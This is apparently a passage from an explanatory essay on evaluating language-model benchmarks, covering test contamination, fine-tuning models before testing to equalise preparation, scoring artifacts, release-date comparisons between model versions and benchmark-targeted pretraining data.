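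A leak could in principle make scores jump at a certain model size even if skill grew smoothly. If a series of models trains on a corpus with a few copies of a test, the smallest may recall almost nothing and the larger ones a good deal, so the score would rise sharply at the size where recall begins. Gu and colleagues found such a threshold for rare facts. Many copies would instead lift even the smallest models above chance.

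### What the adjusted score measures

One objection to the adjustment is that being ready for a task without further training may be a real advantage. Someone who uses a chat model as downloaded benefits from its earlier training on the task, whatever its source. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reply that people rarely use base models without adapting them first, so the score after adaptation matters more. This is a good answer for base models, but a weaker one for the 36 instruction-tuned and chat models they also tested, because users of those models do experience the difference that the adjustment removes. Among those models, the adjustment reduced the newer models' lead from 6.3 points to 0.1 on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K.

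Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, accept this point. They treat the ordinary score as a measure of how a model performs now, and the adjusted score as a measure of its "potential", meaning what it can achieve after adaptation. They fine-tuned 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters separately for each of 24 benchmarks, then compared the benchmarks' rankings of the models using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Fine-tuning raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two benchmarks then put 88% of model pairs in the same order on average, compared with 76% before. This suggests that much of the disagreement between benchmarks came from uneven preparation.

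A second objection is that fine-tuning changes what the test measures. About 600,000 maths problems could teach a weak model some mathematics as well as the format of the test. If the older models caught up on GSM8K by learning mathematics, the newer models' lead reflected a real skill, though one that others could acquire with little training. The objection is weaker for MMLU, where scoring answer texts instead of letters removed the newer models' lead without any fine-tuning, but GSM8K has no comparable second check.

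The result can also depend on the fine-tuning data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small Qwen model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of reasoning problems. Its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. An evaluator's choice of data can therefore affect the ranking, so a comparison is more convincing if it holds across several datasets.

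Fine-tuning isn't always possible either. Many newer benchmarks come without training questions, and some companies don't let outsiders fine-tune their models.

Fine-tuning models on the same task data does not remove the advantage of leaked answers. In experiments by Kocyigit and Yildirim, contaminated models still scored higher than otherwise identical clean models after the same fine-tuning. To remove the advantages of both unequal task preparation and leaked answers, an evaluator has to fine-tune the models on the same task data and then test them on new questions.

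### A small model that matches a large one

It helps to check that both models' answers were scored fairly before looking for a leak. *AuditKIT* (2026), which describes a set of evaluation tools, gives an example using 100 film-review sentences from SST-2. When answers had to match the label almost exactly, Llama-3.1-8B scored 93% and the larger, older Llama-2-13B scored 58%. When a program instead extracted the label from each of the same answers, Llama-2-13B became competitive, which shows that much of the smaller model's lead had come from how it phrased its answers.

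If the scoring is sound, new questions of the same kind and difficulty can show whether recall explains why the small model matches the large one. The comparison should focus on how much the gap between their scores changes. For phi-2 and Llama-2-70B, it changed by about 5 points, and phi-2 went from narrowly leading on GSM8K to trailing on newly written problems. Because both models answer the same two sets of questions, a small difference in difficulty between the sets affects the change in the gap less than it affects either model's score.

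Two models that score the same on new questions may still do so because one has had more practice at the task, which fine-tuning both on the same data can reveal. Base models can also be compared with less computation. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt measured how well untuned models predicted text from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and research papers from 2025, all newer than the models. The resulting ranking agreed well with the benchmark ranking after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models the average was only 0.51, so this method is of little use for them. It could also underrate a specialist model such as phi-1.5, which predicted ordinary text badly.

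When the small model passes these tests, its score may be due to the amount of training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B. The smaller model trained on 15 trillion tokens and the larger on 2 trillion, so Meta used nearly the same compute on both, about 7 × 10²³ and 8 × 10²³ operations. Such a match is valuable because the small model is much cheaper to run, but it would be evidence of a more efficient way to train only if the small model had used less training compute.

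### A new version that beats the last

A new version of a model is usually trained on more recent text, and public benchmarks have had more time to spread into that text. Its developer has also had time to add practice material for the tests on which the last version did badly. Outsiders can seldom see either change. *Position: Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* surveyed 30 models and found only nine whose developers reported how much test material was in the training data or released the data so that others could check.

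The release dates of questions can help separate leakage from real improvement when comparing an old and a new version of a model. Questions published between the two versions' training cutoffs could have leaked only to the new version, while questions published after both cutoffs could have leaked to neither. If the new version leads by 12 points on the first group and 4 on the second, much of its lead on the first is probably due to leakage. The two groups need to be similar in subject and difficulty, because real improvement may also vary with the kind of question.

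Giving both versions of a model the same preparation can show whether the rest of the lead comes from practice. Wang and Heckel did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and versions of it that other teams had trained further for reasoning. In published results, the later versions beat the base model by an average of 27 points. Wang and Heckel gave every model the same reinforcement learning, first on one problem with a known answer and then on the benchmark's questions without their answers. In the second stage, they rewarded a model for giving the answer that most of its own attempts had reached. The 27-point lead nearly vanished, and they conclude that many reported gains in reasoning reflect familiarity with the task.

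Some of that gap came from how the models were tested. Different teams published the scores, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B does far better with a suitable prompt than with its default one. The adjusted scores on MATH-500 are also hard to interpret, because the base model had probably memorised many of the problems and training it on the questions may have helped it recall solutions. Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH-500 and found nearly the same accuracy on the other half, but Qwen had probably seen both halves in pretraining. Their results on other competition problems, and a similar pattern for Llama models, are better evidence that familiarity matters.

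DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a version trained on the outputs of a much stronger model, kept its lead over the adjusted base model, while some other versions lost theirs. We would expect this when a new version has learned something that a little practice can't teach.

### A new data recipe that beats the old one

Researchers who test a new way of choosing training data have an advantage over people who compare finished models, because they can train both models themselves and change only the data, keeping the architecture, the number of parameters and the number of tokens the same. Any difference in score must then come from the data or from chance, and repeated runs can measure how much scores vary by chance. But the data that led to the higher score may contain more of the test, or more practice for it. A filter that selects pages resembling exams will also tend to keep pages that quote exam questions.

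*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that explicitly selects pretraining data to match benchmarks. It ranks web documents by their similarity to the training questions of ten benchmarks and keeps the top tenth by default. The researchers removed text that shared word sequences with the tests, then trained more than 500 models to compare recipes. A model trained on DCLM-baseline needed 2.1 times as much compute to reach the same average score on the ten benchmarks as one trained on the selected data. The researchers acknowledge that models trained on the selected data lose some of their broader abilities.

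As a control, the researchers in the same study chose documents by their similarity to 39 other benchmarks, did not adjust the recipe in response to the results, and tested the models on the original ten. These models still matched or beat the ones trained on existing recipes, which is much stronger evidence for a recipe than a high score on the tests that guided it. The control is incomplete, because many of the 39 benchmarks presumably resemble the ten in form, and skill at answering benchmark questions may carry over from one set to the other. Fine-tuning the competing models on the same task data before testing them would show how much of the gain came from that skill.

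A search for test questions can supplement this control but not replace it, because it doesn't detect practice. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a careful search of 1,535 tasks used to train agents that use the command line. The researchers compared every task with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared wording, near-duplicates and similar meaning.

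The comparison also has to cover more than one model size. In the study of benchmark-targeted data, keeping only the 3% of text most similar to the benchmarks worked best at 10²⁰ operations, while keeping 30% worked best at 10²³. The filter that works best for a small model can therefore be too strict for a large one, even if no test question has leaked.
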